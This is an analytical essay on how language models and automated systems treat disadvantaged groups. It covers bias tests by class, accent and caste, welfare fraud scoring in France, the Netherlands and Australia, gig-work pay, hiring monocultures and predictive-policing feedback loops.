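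The comparison group can also hide an effect. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless ones. One Gemini model scored named applicants from all three racial groups lower than the nameless version on a weak résumé, while a Claude model scored all three higher on strong résumés. Averages also hide differences. Roy's team cites an experiment in which models gave higher scores to women's names but lower scores to Black men's names. Suppose a model scores white men 70, Black men 68, white women 72 and Black women 74. The average is 71 for both races, so a test of race alone would show no difference. Crenshaw made the same point about the courts that considered race and sex separately.

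### Class, accent and caste

Tests of class bias also give different results when a prompt states a person's class than when it only implies it. *SocioEval* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a test by the AI security company Enkrypt AI, asked 13 models 240 questions each, such as whether to hire an upper-class or a working-class person on the basis of their clothes. The researchers judged one of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers biased (0.42%), compared with 81 of Mistral Small's (33.75%). The Claude models mostly refused to choose. But indirect signs of class, such as occupation or neighbourhood, led to biased answers rather than refusals. The overall rate does not show which class the biased answers disadvantaged. Bias was more frequent when the questions compared upper-class people with upper-middle-class people than when they compared them with working-class people.

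In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025), models acting as college admissions officers strongly preferred applicants who said they were the first in their family to attend college or were eligible for a fee waiver. The models also modestly preferred applicants from richer postcodes and private schools, so an applicant who is poor but doesn't say so could lose out. University prestige may have a similar effect in hiring. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models still favour applicants from prestigious universities after training has reduced bias based on names.

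Language models can give different university advice to people of different classes. In *Where Should I Study?* (2025), the universities that a Mistral model recommended to people with low-class profiles scored 41% lower for reputation than those it recommended to people with high-class profiles. Cheaper universities may suit some people with low-class profiles, but others could miss scholarships they would qualify for. Models also link race to class. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "lower class" 12% of the time when asked for a Black person's socioeconomic status, and 4% of the time for a white person's.

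Models that process speech can treat people differently according to their accents. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared the answers that three such models gave to speakers with different accents. Answers to people with Eastern European accents won only 31.6% of the comparisons, the lowest share for any accent, yet 88% of the comparisons of respectfulness were ties. The models were similarly polite to everyone but less helpful to some, which a user would find hard to notice. In a set of recordings from 24 speakers, *VIBE* (2026) found that answers varied more by accent when models gave advice (an average score of 8.25) than when they reviewed job candidates (1.97). In a simulation in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025), however, models played the employers, and a foreign accent cut an applicant's odds of a positive decision by about 23%.

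The evidence on caste, the hereditary ranking of groups in South Asia, is mixed. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) gave models stories about two people and asked questions that the stories did not answer, so the correct response was that nobody could tell. A score of zero means no lean towards the stereotype. When cues only hinted at caste, open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 0.60, the highest of any characteristic tested. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23. When the story contained the answer, the scores fell to between 0.03 and 0.14. These results are more reassuring for decisions based on full information than for those where a model has to guess.

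Roy found little or no bias, but tested surnames on résumés full of relevant evidence, so that finding does not contradict this. Stating the group directly gave a different result. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) put 39,150 questions about pay and prices in the Indian technology sector to nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The questions differed only in one label for caste, religion, region, gender, disability or type of settlement. The recommended figures differed by 20.2% on average, roughly the difference between 1,000,000 and 1,225,000 rupees. But the calculation ignores which group got the lower figure, so random variation in the answers also raises the average. It measures how far a label can move the advice, but cannot by itself show that lower castes receive worse advice.

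Telling language models to ignore caste may not stop them from treating castes differently. In *Sima AIunty* (2026), a test of matchmaking, differences by caste persisted despite this instruction.

### From test answers to decisions

Some tests ask a model to decide a murder case from a tweet, or to choose between janitor and software engineer from one sentence. No court and few employers would use a model this way. The tests remove almost all the relevant information, so little besides a stereotype can influence the answer. They show that a model has an association, but not how often it would change a decision about someone with a full application. Abdullah and Orji state that they measured probabilities, not decisions. A similar caution appears in the title of *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026). The résumé experiments are closer to practice, and the gaps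 between groups are mostly a few points or less.

Developers have done some of the most realistic studies. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) used real ChatGPT requests and varied the user's name. It found no overall difference in answer quality by gender, race or ethnicity, and judged that fewer than 1% of the differences linked to names reflected a harmful stereotype. Alex Tamkin's team at Anthropic reported that Claude 2 favoured minority groups in hypothetical decisions, which *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) contrasts with an outside study in which GPT-4 disadvantaged them. The companies deserve credit for publishing these results, and the findings of *SocioEval* and Gao's team suggest that training can greatly reduce the forms of bias it targets. But names and stated identities are the easiest cues to test, and a model could pass both companies' tests and still mark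 down a dialect, as Törnberg's results show.

Small biases in a model's text can still affect what people do, as they did with the recommendation letters in Bohren and colleagues' hiring experiment. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's biased recommendations changed the choices of the people reviewing them, so a manager's final approval is not a reliable safeguard.

Many speakers of African American English switch to standard English for job applications, which should limit the effect of dialect on résumé screening. Switching takes effort that other applicants don't have to make, and it is harder in a recorded interview or a quick message to a landlord.

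## How automation bears on welfare claimants and low-paid workers

People who live on benefits depend on a single agency, whereas a job applicant who suspects that an employer's software has marked them down can at least apply elsewhere. Young argued that this dependence exposes claimants to the arbitrary authority of officials. Software extends that authority, because an agency can now search millions of files for suspicious cases and demand money before anyone has read the files.

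In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks compared automated welfare systems to nineteenth-century poorhouses, calling them a "digital poorhouse". One of her cases was Indiana, which in 2006 handed much of its welfare administration to a private contractor that used call centres and online forms. In the first three years, the state turned down about a million applications, 54% more than in the previous three. A common reason was "failure to cooperate", which could mean a missing document or an unanswered phone call.

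### Who comes under suspicion

Eubanks also studied Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where a model helps staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The county's records covered people who used public services, such as public mental health care, but not those who paid for a private therapist or a nanny. The model therefore had far more data on poor families, some of which existed only because they had asked for help.

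France's national family benefits fund, Cnaf, and its local offices support 13.8 million households, which contain nearly half the population. According to Amnesty International (2024), an algorithm gives every claimant a monthly score between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability of an overpayment.

The police can also have someone's benefits checked. La Quadrature du Net (2026), a French digital rights group, says the police request several thousand checks a year through local anti-fraud committees and need give no reason beyond suspicion. A former inspector told the group that colleagues noted the number plates of cars outside a claimant's home and asked the police who owned them, to find out whether she lived alone. Most people who face this kind of check are women. The group also says that police requests particularly target young people from ethnic minorities and residents of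 poor neighbourhoods, but gives no figures. If the group is right, heavy policing of a neighbourhood can lead to benefit checks there as well as arrests. In November 2026 the group went to court over the agreements and laws that allow this exchange of information.

### How the French score works

Cnaf's model predicts whether a household has been overpaid by more than €600 over six months, not whether it has committed fraud. People whose income or family situation keeps changing have more to report and more chances to make a mistake.

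Cnaf introduced a new version of its model in January 2026 and published the code. The model multiplies a household's odds of an overpayment by a number for each of its characteristics. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court submission, lists many of these numbers. In the part of the model for periods before pre-filled income forms, receiving an average of more than €250 a month from the *prime d'activité*, a top-up for low-paid workers, multiplies the odds by 2.7. A recent move into self-employment multiplies them by 1.8, and an income of twice the minimum wage by 0.5. If two households would otherwise each have a 5% risk, that of a newly self-employed courier who receives more than €250 a month from the top-up would have a risk of about 20%, while that of someone on twice the minimum wage would have a risk of less than 3%.

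Inspectors then see files in order of score, which widens the differences between groups. Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), the minutes of an ethics committee working group, reports that 31% of single-parent families had a lengthy overpayment, compared with 18% of all claimants. These families accounted for 27% of the large, lengthy overpayments but 49% of the households in the top 1% of scores under the previous model.

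These figures imply that single-parent families make up roughly 16% of claimant households. If Cnaf checked the 138,000 households with the highest scores, about half would be single-parent families. A single-parent family would then be about twice as likely as another household to have been overpaid but about five times as likely to be checked, and this could happen even if the model scored every household accurately.

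Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) gives the official reply. The new model leaves out nationality, gender, address and the results of earlier checks, but includes people's economic situation, which Cnaf calls unavoidable. An inspector makes the final decision. The model selects fewer than 1% of the 31.5 million checks made each year, but that total includes automatic data comparisons between agencies. Among checks in which staff ask for documents or meet the claimant, it selects 6.5%, or about 160,000 in 2024.

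The evidence on the inspectors' role is mixed. According to the minutes, they check nearly all the files in the top 1%. But under the old model, 37% of files scoring at least 0.9 went unchecked for a year, which suggests that a high score did not automatically lead to a check.

Leaving nationality out of the model has not removed the pattern either. La Quadrature du Net cites an internal Cnaf study in which households with a member from outside the European Union were over-represented among the top 5% of scores in both the old model and the new one. Cnaf has disputed the study's reliability in court. A speaker at a hearing in the Assemblée nationale cited a 2012 Cnaf circular that told offices to target people born outside the EU. Cnaf answered that it no longer applied the circular and that a neutral algorithm now selected the cases, but it refused to let the inquiry see the algorithm.

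Fifteen organisations challenged the scoring algorithm before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024, and ten more joined them later. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that the national ombudsman also told the court that the algorithm discriminates. In January 2026, La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing that spring.

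### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands refunds part of the cost of childcare to parents who work or study. It pays in advance and calculates the exact amount later, so parents may have to return some of the money. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authority, which runs the scheme, adopted a "risk classification model" in 2013 to find applications that might be inaccurate or fraudulent. The model adjusted itself as it received new data. One of its inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and it gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch citizenship.

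If the model selected a family, the authority immediately stopped the family's payments and a civil servant reviewed the file, without being able to see what had produced the score. Parents had to send further evidence that they were entitled to the benefit, but the authority consistently refused to tell them which document was missing or what it thought was false. Many parents failed for years to prove their innocence because they didn't know what they were accused of.

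A missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late payment of the parents' own contribution, was enough for the authority to reclaim everything it had paid. Officials could also label the parents as fraudsters, however minor the error. If such parents owed more than €3,000, the authority automatically recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence and refused to let them repay in instalments. It adopted this threshold to process thousands of requests faster.

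These rules did not mention class, but they were hardest on poor families. The state refunded up to 96% of childcare costs for parents on low incomes and 33.3% for those on high incomes. Suppose two families each spend €8,000 on childcare, forget the same signature and are both labelled as fraudsters. The poorer family must repay €7,680 immediately. The richer family must repay €2,664 and can still ask to pay in instalments.

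The authority also had a financial reason to be harsh, because it had to recover enough money to pay for its new detection methods. Families lost their homes and jobs, and some parents divorced or became ill.

A news report in the AI Incident Database describes secret blacklists that the tax authority kept for two decades. Being listed raised a person's childcare risk score, which McMillon would call a spillover. The lists included both credible and unsubstantiated signs of fraud, and an audit found that the authority had focused on people with "a non-Western appearance". People could not find out why they were on a list or challenge their inclusion.

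By 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 each in compensation. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. According to a Politico article included in testimony to the Maryland General Assembly, the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for handling data on applicants' dual nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely as those of Dutch descent to be selected for checks or enforcement.

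The model was only one cause of the scandal, as Amnesty International acknowledges. Removing citizenship from it would have changed which families the authority investigated, but the authority could still have ruined them over a missing signature. If a high score had led only to a letter asking for the signature, the discrimination would still have been wrong but would have done far less damage.

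### Rotterdam's model and Australia's simple rule

Rotterdam used machine learning to score its welfare recipients, who numbered about 30,000. *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, an investigation by the European newsroom Lighthouse Reports, says the city's data on each person ranged from their address to their hobbies and history of mental illness. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and its training data, then reconstructed the system to test it. Their article, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, found that the system was inaccurate and discriminated by ethnicity and gender. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell told Lighthouse Reports (2023) that its predictions were essentially "random guessing". Rotterdam therefore could not defend its system on grounds of accuracy, as Cnaf defended its own.

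The city paused the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors found that people could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes say the model was permanently ended in 2023. They argue that the city could have foreseen the harm to migrant mothers by examining the model's categories and their history in Dutch welfare policy.

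Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, did comparable damage with simple arithmetic. Welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight. The scheme compared these reports with annual tax records by assuming that people had earned the same amount every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while she receives benefits. Her annual income is A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average. Robodebt would count A$1,000 as unreported income in every fortnight of her claim. A steady wage would match its average, so the error fell on people with casual or interrupted work.

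The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme notes that the government pursued debts going back to the financial year 2010–11. A claimant might therefore need payslips several years old to show that the calculation was wrong. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that some people could not respond because of disability or distress, and that private debt collectors pursued some of the debts. Claimants who appealed often won, and a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases, but each successful appeal helped only the claimant who brought it, and the government continued the scheme until 2019.

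According to The New Daily (2023), the Australian government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people through the Robodebt scheme, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. The Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

### The case for targeted checks

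Governments have good reasons to look for overpayments. French family benefits cost €108.6 billion in 2024, and fraud takes money from a system that poor people depend on. Cnaf says that checks also uncover benefits that people were owed but did not receive, although its model is designed to find overpayments. An honest claimant may prefer an early correction to a large debt two years later.

An amendment proposed in the Assemblée nationale would have required random checks wherever there was no sign of fraud. Random checks would spread the burden evenly, but more of them would be unnecessary. On Cnaf's figures, about 18 of every 100 households chosen at random would have a lengthy overpayment, compared with 31 of every 100 single-parent families. Targeting therefore finds more errors per check, but concentrates checks on people who already have less money and time. Random checks can also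 reveal errors in groups that inspectors seldom examine. An agency could combine the two methods and limit how often it checks the same household.

In the United Kingdom, the Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that the department's analysis had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department replied that the model did not raise immediate concerns about discrimination and that staff always made the decision. A 2025 act also lets the department require banks to check accounts that receive certain benefits for signs that the holders are not entitled to them.

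Denmark's benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, uses up to 60 models, according to Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024). It uses one to identify people who claim as single but may live with a partner, and another to identify people with ties to foreign countries. The agency rejected the charge that its use of the models amounted to social scoring. In Sweden, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found in 2024 that a model for parental benefits disproportionately flagged women, people on low incomes and people with foreign backgrounds. The Swedish agency said it complied with the law and that revealing more would help people cheat.

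Secrecy may hinder fraudsters, but it also makes an honest mistake harder to challenge. Cnaf deserves credit for publishing its code, which suggests that an agency can reveal a good deal and still run checks.

In the Netherlands, Amsterdam tried to build its own fair fraud-detection model. In May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported.

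Preventing errors may do more good than searching for them. Since March 2025, France has pre-filled much of the income information for claimants of its minimum income benefit and the *prime d'activité*. The new model accounts for this change, but one of its inputs is whether a claimant has corrected the official figure downwards, so claimants who spot a mistake in the state's data have to consider how their correction will look.

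### Pay and power in data labelling

Many people with irregular incomes now work for software companies or under the direction of software. Data labellers tag images, rate chatbot answers and mark offensive text so that developers can train models. In 2023, Time magazine reported on workers in Kenya who read descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI build a filter. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts with their employer, Sama, set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Sama had to pay for managers and offices out of the difference, but this is still the sort of transfer that Young called exploitation.

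Unpaid time lowers wages further on platforms that pay by the task. Suppose a task takes a minute and pays 10 cents, which looks like $6 an hour. If the worker also spends 30 seconds finding each task, and clients reject a fifth of the results without paying, the real wage is $3.20. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara et al., 2018) found that the median wage was about $2 an hour and that only 4% of workers earned more than the US federal minimum of $7.25.

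Labelling jobs may still be better than the local alternatives, and many workers choose them for that reason. Haslanger's sweatshop worker also stays because she has no better choice, which is why consent alone does not settle whether an arrangement is exploitative. Labellers also fit Young's description of powerlessness, since they follow detailed instructions and seldom have a say in them. The doctors, lawyers and programmers whom AI developers now hire to write and check training data fit it less well and earn many times more than labellers, so the industry has reproduced Young's division between professionals and other workers.

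### Management by algorithm

Software also allocates shifts, sets pay and disciplines workers in ordinary jobs. In a 2025 survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), about 90% of American managers said their firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff. Many of these tools are simple, and some workers benefit from more predictable schedules. The effects are clearest on platforms for drivers and couriers, where an app does most of the managing.

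In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Reuben Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers, who had requested their records from the company. In 2023 Uber introduced a system that varies fares and drivers' pay separately, so drivers could no longer work out one from the other. Uber's median share of the fare then rose from 25% to 29%. After inflation, drivers' average earnings fell from more than £22 an hour to about £19, before costs such as fuel. The drivers volunteered their data and may not be typical, and other changes in the market could explain part of the fall. Uber disputed the findings.

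The drivers' loss of information matters even apart from the money, because workers who cannot tell how a company calculates their pay have little basis for negotiating it or choosing between jobs.

Human Rights Watch surveyed American platform workers for *The Gig Trap* (2025). Those in Texas earned a median of about $5 an hour, including tips and after expenses. Some workers had also lost access to their accounts and therefore their income. Nearly half of them were later cleared of wrongdoing. Like the Dutch parents, they were penalized while they tried to prove their innocence.

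A human reviewer does not always help. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber staff had played little more than a symbolic part in decisions to dismiss drivers for alleged fraud. The European Union's Platform Work Directive now requires a person to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must also give written reasons and review the decision if the worker asks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. The directive does not set a minimum rate of pay or limit the share a platform can keep.

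## How automated decisions add up across employers and over time

Applying elsewhere helps a rejected jobseeker only if the next employer might decide differently. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) retells a case from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). One firm after another turned down Kyle Behm, who eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently detected his mental health condition. A US lawsuit against Workday, whose recruitment software many employers use, also concerns repeated rejections.

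Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers use the same or similar models. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole harvest if everyone plants the same crop. The main worry is systemic rejection, in which every decision-maker that a person applies to turns them down. An auditor who checks only one employer will not see this pattern, just as an observer who inspects one wire of Frye's birdcage will not see why the bird is trapped.

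### Twenty employers and one ranking

Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same 20 firms, and each firm interviews the top quarter of its own ranking, for a total of 5,000 interviews. If the rankings are independent, an applicant has a 75% chance of being rejected by any one firm. The chance of being rejected by all 20 is 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3%, so only about three people get no interview. If the firms all use the same ranking, the same 250 people get all 5,000 interviews and the other 750 get none.

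Real employers fall between these extremes, because some applicants suit a job better than others and competent recruiters often agree about them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how far different models agree. They had 20 language models from five companies score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms hiring for the same job, each of which picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants still got no interview, which would be 200 people in the example above.

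Some of those applicants may simply have been unsuitable. To find out whether the models shared mistakes, the researchers rated 450 of the résumé and job pairs by hand and measured how far each model's score was from the human rating. For typical models from different companies, the correlation between these differences was about 0.65. This figure probably overstates the shared error, because a mistaken human rating makes both models look wrong in the same direction.

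Multiple-choice questions avoid that problem because they have correct answers. Among 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. Employers who buy from different suppliers may therefore get increasingly similar judgements as models improve.

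### Applicants who played the same games

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies real applicants using records from pymetrics, whose software screened 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model recommends applicants who score above 0.5. About 42% of applications scored too low to be recommended, and employers were unlikely to consider them further.

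Most people who applied to several employers faced a different model at each one. But the models relied on much of the same evidence, because all positions shared 12 of the games and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. Among the 522 who applied to exactly ten, 4% got none, which is only about 20 people. If every position had independently rejected 42% of its applicants, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. That calculation is rough because some positions are more selective than others. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's actual rejection rate to calculate how often every position would reject the same applicant if the decisions were independent, and this systemic rejection was still significantly more common than that.

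Bommasani and colleagues also reanalysed the hiring experiment by Kline and colleagues and found that systemic rejection was about as common as independent decisions would predict. They suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore be distinctive of screening by a single supplier. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline's team designed the fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so separate human recruiters would also reject some of the same people. The pymetrics records contain no independent measure of ability that could distinguish this effect from that of a shared supplier.

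When pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people don't apply for hundreds of unrelated jobs, so Bommasani and colleagues simulated people applying only to positions connected to their real choices through shared applicants. In the simulation, people had to send 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation meant only that a recruiter would consider the applicant.

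The racial disparity was also larger in some positions than overall. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. US regulators generally check whether a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's, and this gap is well within that limit. But in about 11% of positions, the rate for Black applicants fell below the limit by a statistically significant margin, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. The true extent of the disparity is uncertain because about 60% of applicants had not stated their race. These figures cover single decisions, so they do not establish that Black applicants were more likely to get no recommendation anywhere.

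### Which groups the models exclude

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested directly whether systemic exclusion affects some groups more than others. They compared ten open-weight language models before and after post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In each test, a model received a vacancy and two short profiles for the same occupation, then chose one applicant to call back. The researchers changed the name and graduation date on one profile to suggest that the applicant was Black or white, male or female, and under 35 or over 45.

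One study of ten AI models counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the models chose that person less than half the time. Choosing by coin toss would exclude about 1% of applicants. The models excluded 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% afterwards. Most of the increase seems to have come from agreement about qualifications, since applicants' skills, degrees and job titles explained 16.5% of the variation in the models' choices after post-training, up from 9.3%.

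After post-training, exclusion ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight combinations of race, gender and age. Age explained most of the difference, with exclusion averaging 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. The models tended to favour Black and female applicants, as many of the newer models did in Gao's résumé tests. Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training made exclusion more unequal. The gap between the highest and lowest rates did widen, from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest fell from nearly three to less than two.

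These results don't support the fear that monoculture will mainly shut out women and Black applicants, at least when a name is the only sign of race or gender. Other cues may produce a different pattern. For example, every model in Törnberg's experiment marked down African American English, so an applicant who uses the dialect could face the same bias at every firm. Bone and colleagues also used synthetic profiles and a forced choice between two people, a situation employers rarely face.

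### Whether a shared ranking leaves more people jobless

Hedden and Raghavan argue that critics of monoculture confuse not getting an interview with not getting a job. If the 20 firms in the earlier example have one vacancy each, 980 of the 1,000 applicants will go without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. With a shared ranking, the first firm hires the top applicant, the second hires the runner-up, and so on. A shared ranking would leave more people jobless if each firm hired everyone above a fixed score, but only because independent rankings would then create more jobs, which Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to expect.

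Kim and colleagues reached a similar result when they simulated 30 firms with one vacancy each and 60 applicants who could choose between offers. Half the applicants got no job, however the firms ranked them. When the firms shared a model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the same people received several offers. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job under a shared model, but multiplied it by about seven when each firm ranked people at random. This smaller advantage may help applicants who lack the time or money for a long search.

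The objection refutes the claim that monoculture must increase unemployment, but it doesn't settle who becomes unemployed. Suppose 100 equally able people, 20 of them from one group, apply for 50 jobs. Of the five hiring models available, one always ranks that group last and the other four treat everyone alike. Without any bias, 10 of the 20 would get jobs on average. If the firms divide equally between the five models, the average falls to between 8 and 9, depending on which firms hire first. If all the firms use the same model, chosen at random, the average is 8, but there is a four-in-five chance that the group does as well as everyone else and a one-in-five chance that none of its members gets a job.

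In this case, sharing a model makes little difference to the group's average prospects, but it creates a risk of total exclusion. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture is worse for a group if every available model is extremely biased against one group or another. But they point out that a mixture of models can also shut out a group by chance, even when no model ranks that group's members last. Dividing firms between suppliers also doesn't protect anyone if all the models have the same bias. The correlations that Kim's team measured therefore matter more than the number of software suppliers.

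Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to find and correct in one shared model than in the combined effect of many. But this advantage depends on access to data, and Bommasani and colleagues note that pymetrics was unusual in sharing its data with outsiders. They also note that publishing the results may discourage other companies from doing the same.

The assumption of a fixed number of places also fits hiring better than lending. An employer with a vacancy can keep going down its list of applicants until someone accepts. A lender that considers an applicant too risky may make one fewer loan, so if all lenders adopt the same model and cut-off, more people could end up without credit.

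A shared ranking may also exclude the same people year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm would take account of new qualifications and recent work, and that separate algorithms can also keep rejecting the same person. Their reply is reasonable when applied to a whole career but less reassuring for a single job search. Someone who did badly in the pymetrics games could not replace the results for most of a year. Employers are also less willing to interview people who have been out of work for a long time, so early rejections can lead to later ones even after the scores change.

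### How patrols create the records that direct later patrols

Hiring systems could create feedback loops, in which a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from. The company pymetrics, for example, trains its models on a client's current employees. If the client hires the people a model recommends, they may become training examples for the next model. The best-studied feedback loops are in predictive policing, where crime forecasts direct patrols.

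In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated such a system with drug crime in Oakland, California, and found that it would repeatedly send police to poor and minority neighbourhoods. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a simple mathematical model to explain why this happens. It has two neighbourhoods, A and B, and one police officer. An urn contains a ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. The model repeats these steps every day:

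1. The police draw a ball at random, send the officer to the neighbourhood of that colour, and put the ball back.
2. The officer may or may not discover a crime there, depending on the neighbourhood's crime rate.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

The officer can discover crime only in the neighbourhood patrolled that day. Suppose the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones because police used to patrol A more heavily, although crime is equally common in both places. Each day's patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime. Over about 100 days, the officer finds six crimes during 60 days in A and four during 40 days in B. The urn now contains 66 red balls and 44 black ones, still a ratio of 60 to 40. On average, the new data confirm the old imbalance, however long the police continue.

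In the model, even a slightly higher crime rate in one neighbourhood leads to a growing imbalance in patrols. If a patrol has an 11% chance of discovering a crime in A and a 10% chance in B, a proportionate allocation would give A about 52% of patrols, but A's share approaches 100%. A receives more patrols because it has more recorded crime, and each of those patrols is also slightly more likely than a patrol in B to add another record.

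How fast this happens depends on the difference in crime rates. Ignoring random variation, if A and B start with equal numbers of balls, A's records must grow about 2,000-fold before A gets twice as many patrols as B. If crime is twice as common in A, fourfold growth is enough. The model is therefore a poor guide to how soon a city with small differences in crime would see a runaway loop, even though the final result is the same.

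Police also learn about crime from residents, who can report it whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues showed that these reports weaken the loop but do not remove it. Suppose residents report two crimes a day in A and one in B, and a patrol discovers two more a day if sent to A or one more if sent to B. A has two-thirds of the crime, but the police will eventually send it about 73% of patrols.

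The researchers also proposed correcting the data by discarding more of the discoveries from places that police visit often. If A receives 80% of patrols and B receives 20%, the police keep 20% of discoveries from A and 80% of those from B, chosen at random. With equal crime rates of 10%, 100 days of patrols produce about eight discoveries in A and two in B. After the correction, each neighbourhood contributes an average of 1.6 new records, so A is no longer overrepresented. The police can then learn the relative crime rates, but only if an officer is equally likely to notice a given crime in either place. The method would not correct for officers who search people more readily in A.

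### What later research found

Commercial systems are more complicated than the urn. PredPol, one of the first, divided cities into squares 500 feet wide and calculated a risk for each:

risk in square *i* at time *t* = μᵢ + Σ θωe^(−ω(t − tₙ))

Here μᵢ is the square's long-term crime rate and tₙ is the time of an earlier crime there. Each earlier crime raises the risk by an amount that shrinks over time. The constants θ and ω control the size of the increase and how quickly it fades. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studied a city where officers received a list of the 24 riskiest squares in each district for every shift. A small difference in recorded crime could therefore decide whether a square appeared on the list.

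*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's method with ordinary hot-spots policing, which sends officers where recent crime has been most concentrated. The simulations covered 300 days in Baltimore under eight combinations of police numbers, crime types and reporting. PredPol's method detected the most crime on average in seven of the eight, and produced the smallest average gap in police numbers between Black and white neighbourhoods in five. But its distribution of police among neighbourhoods became more unequal over time in all eight. The same happened in six with hot-spots policing based on the previous month's crimes, so abandoning the software would not by itself have ended the feedback.

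In simulations of Baltimore, PredPol's method moved patrols towards Black neighbourhoods over time when it used records of aggravated assault, but mostly towards white ones when it used records of all crimes. Even then, Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations. Semsar and colleagues treated the city's records as a complete list of crimes and assumed the same reporting rate everywhere, so their simulation leaves out two of the most likely sources of bias.

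Crime predictions can depend heavily on how often victims report crimes. Semsar and colleagues describe a study by Nil-Jana Akpinar and others, who simulated crime in Bogotá using each district's rates of victimisation and reporting. The software predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom went to the police. Residents there would lose protection, whereas the harm in Lum and Isaac's simulation was excessive patrols.

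Evidence from real predictions and patrols is harder to obtain. The Markup (2021) analysed PredPol forecasts for dozens of American cities, taken from more than seven million that the news site Gizmodo had found unprotected online. The Markup found that the software disproportionately targeted Black, Latino and low-income neighbourhoods. The analysis shows where the forecasts directed police, but not whether the patrols then produced the records used for later forecasts.

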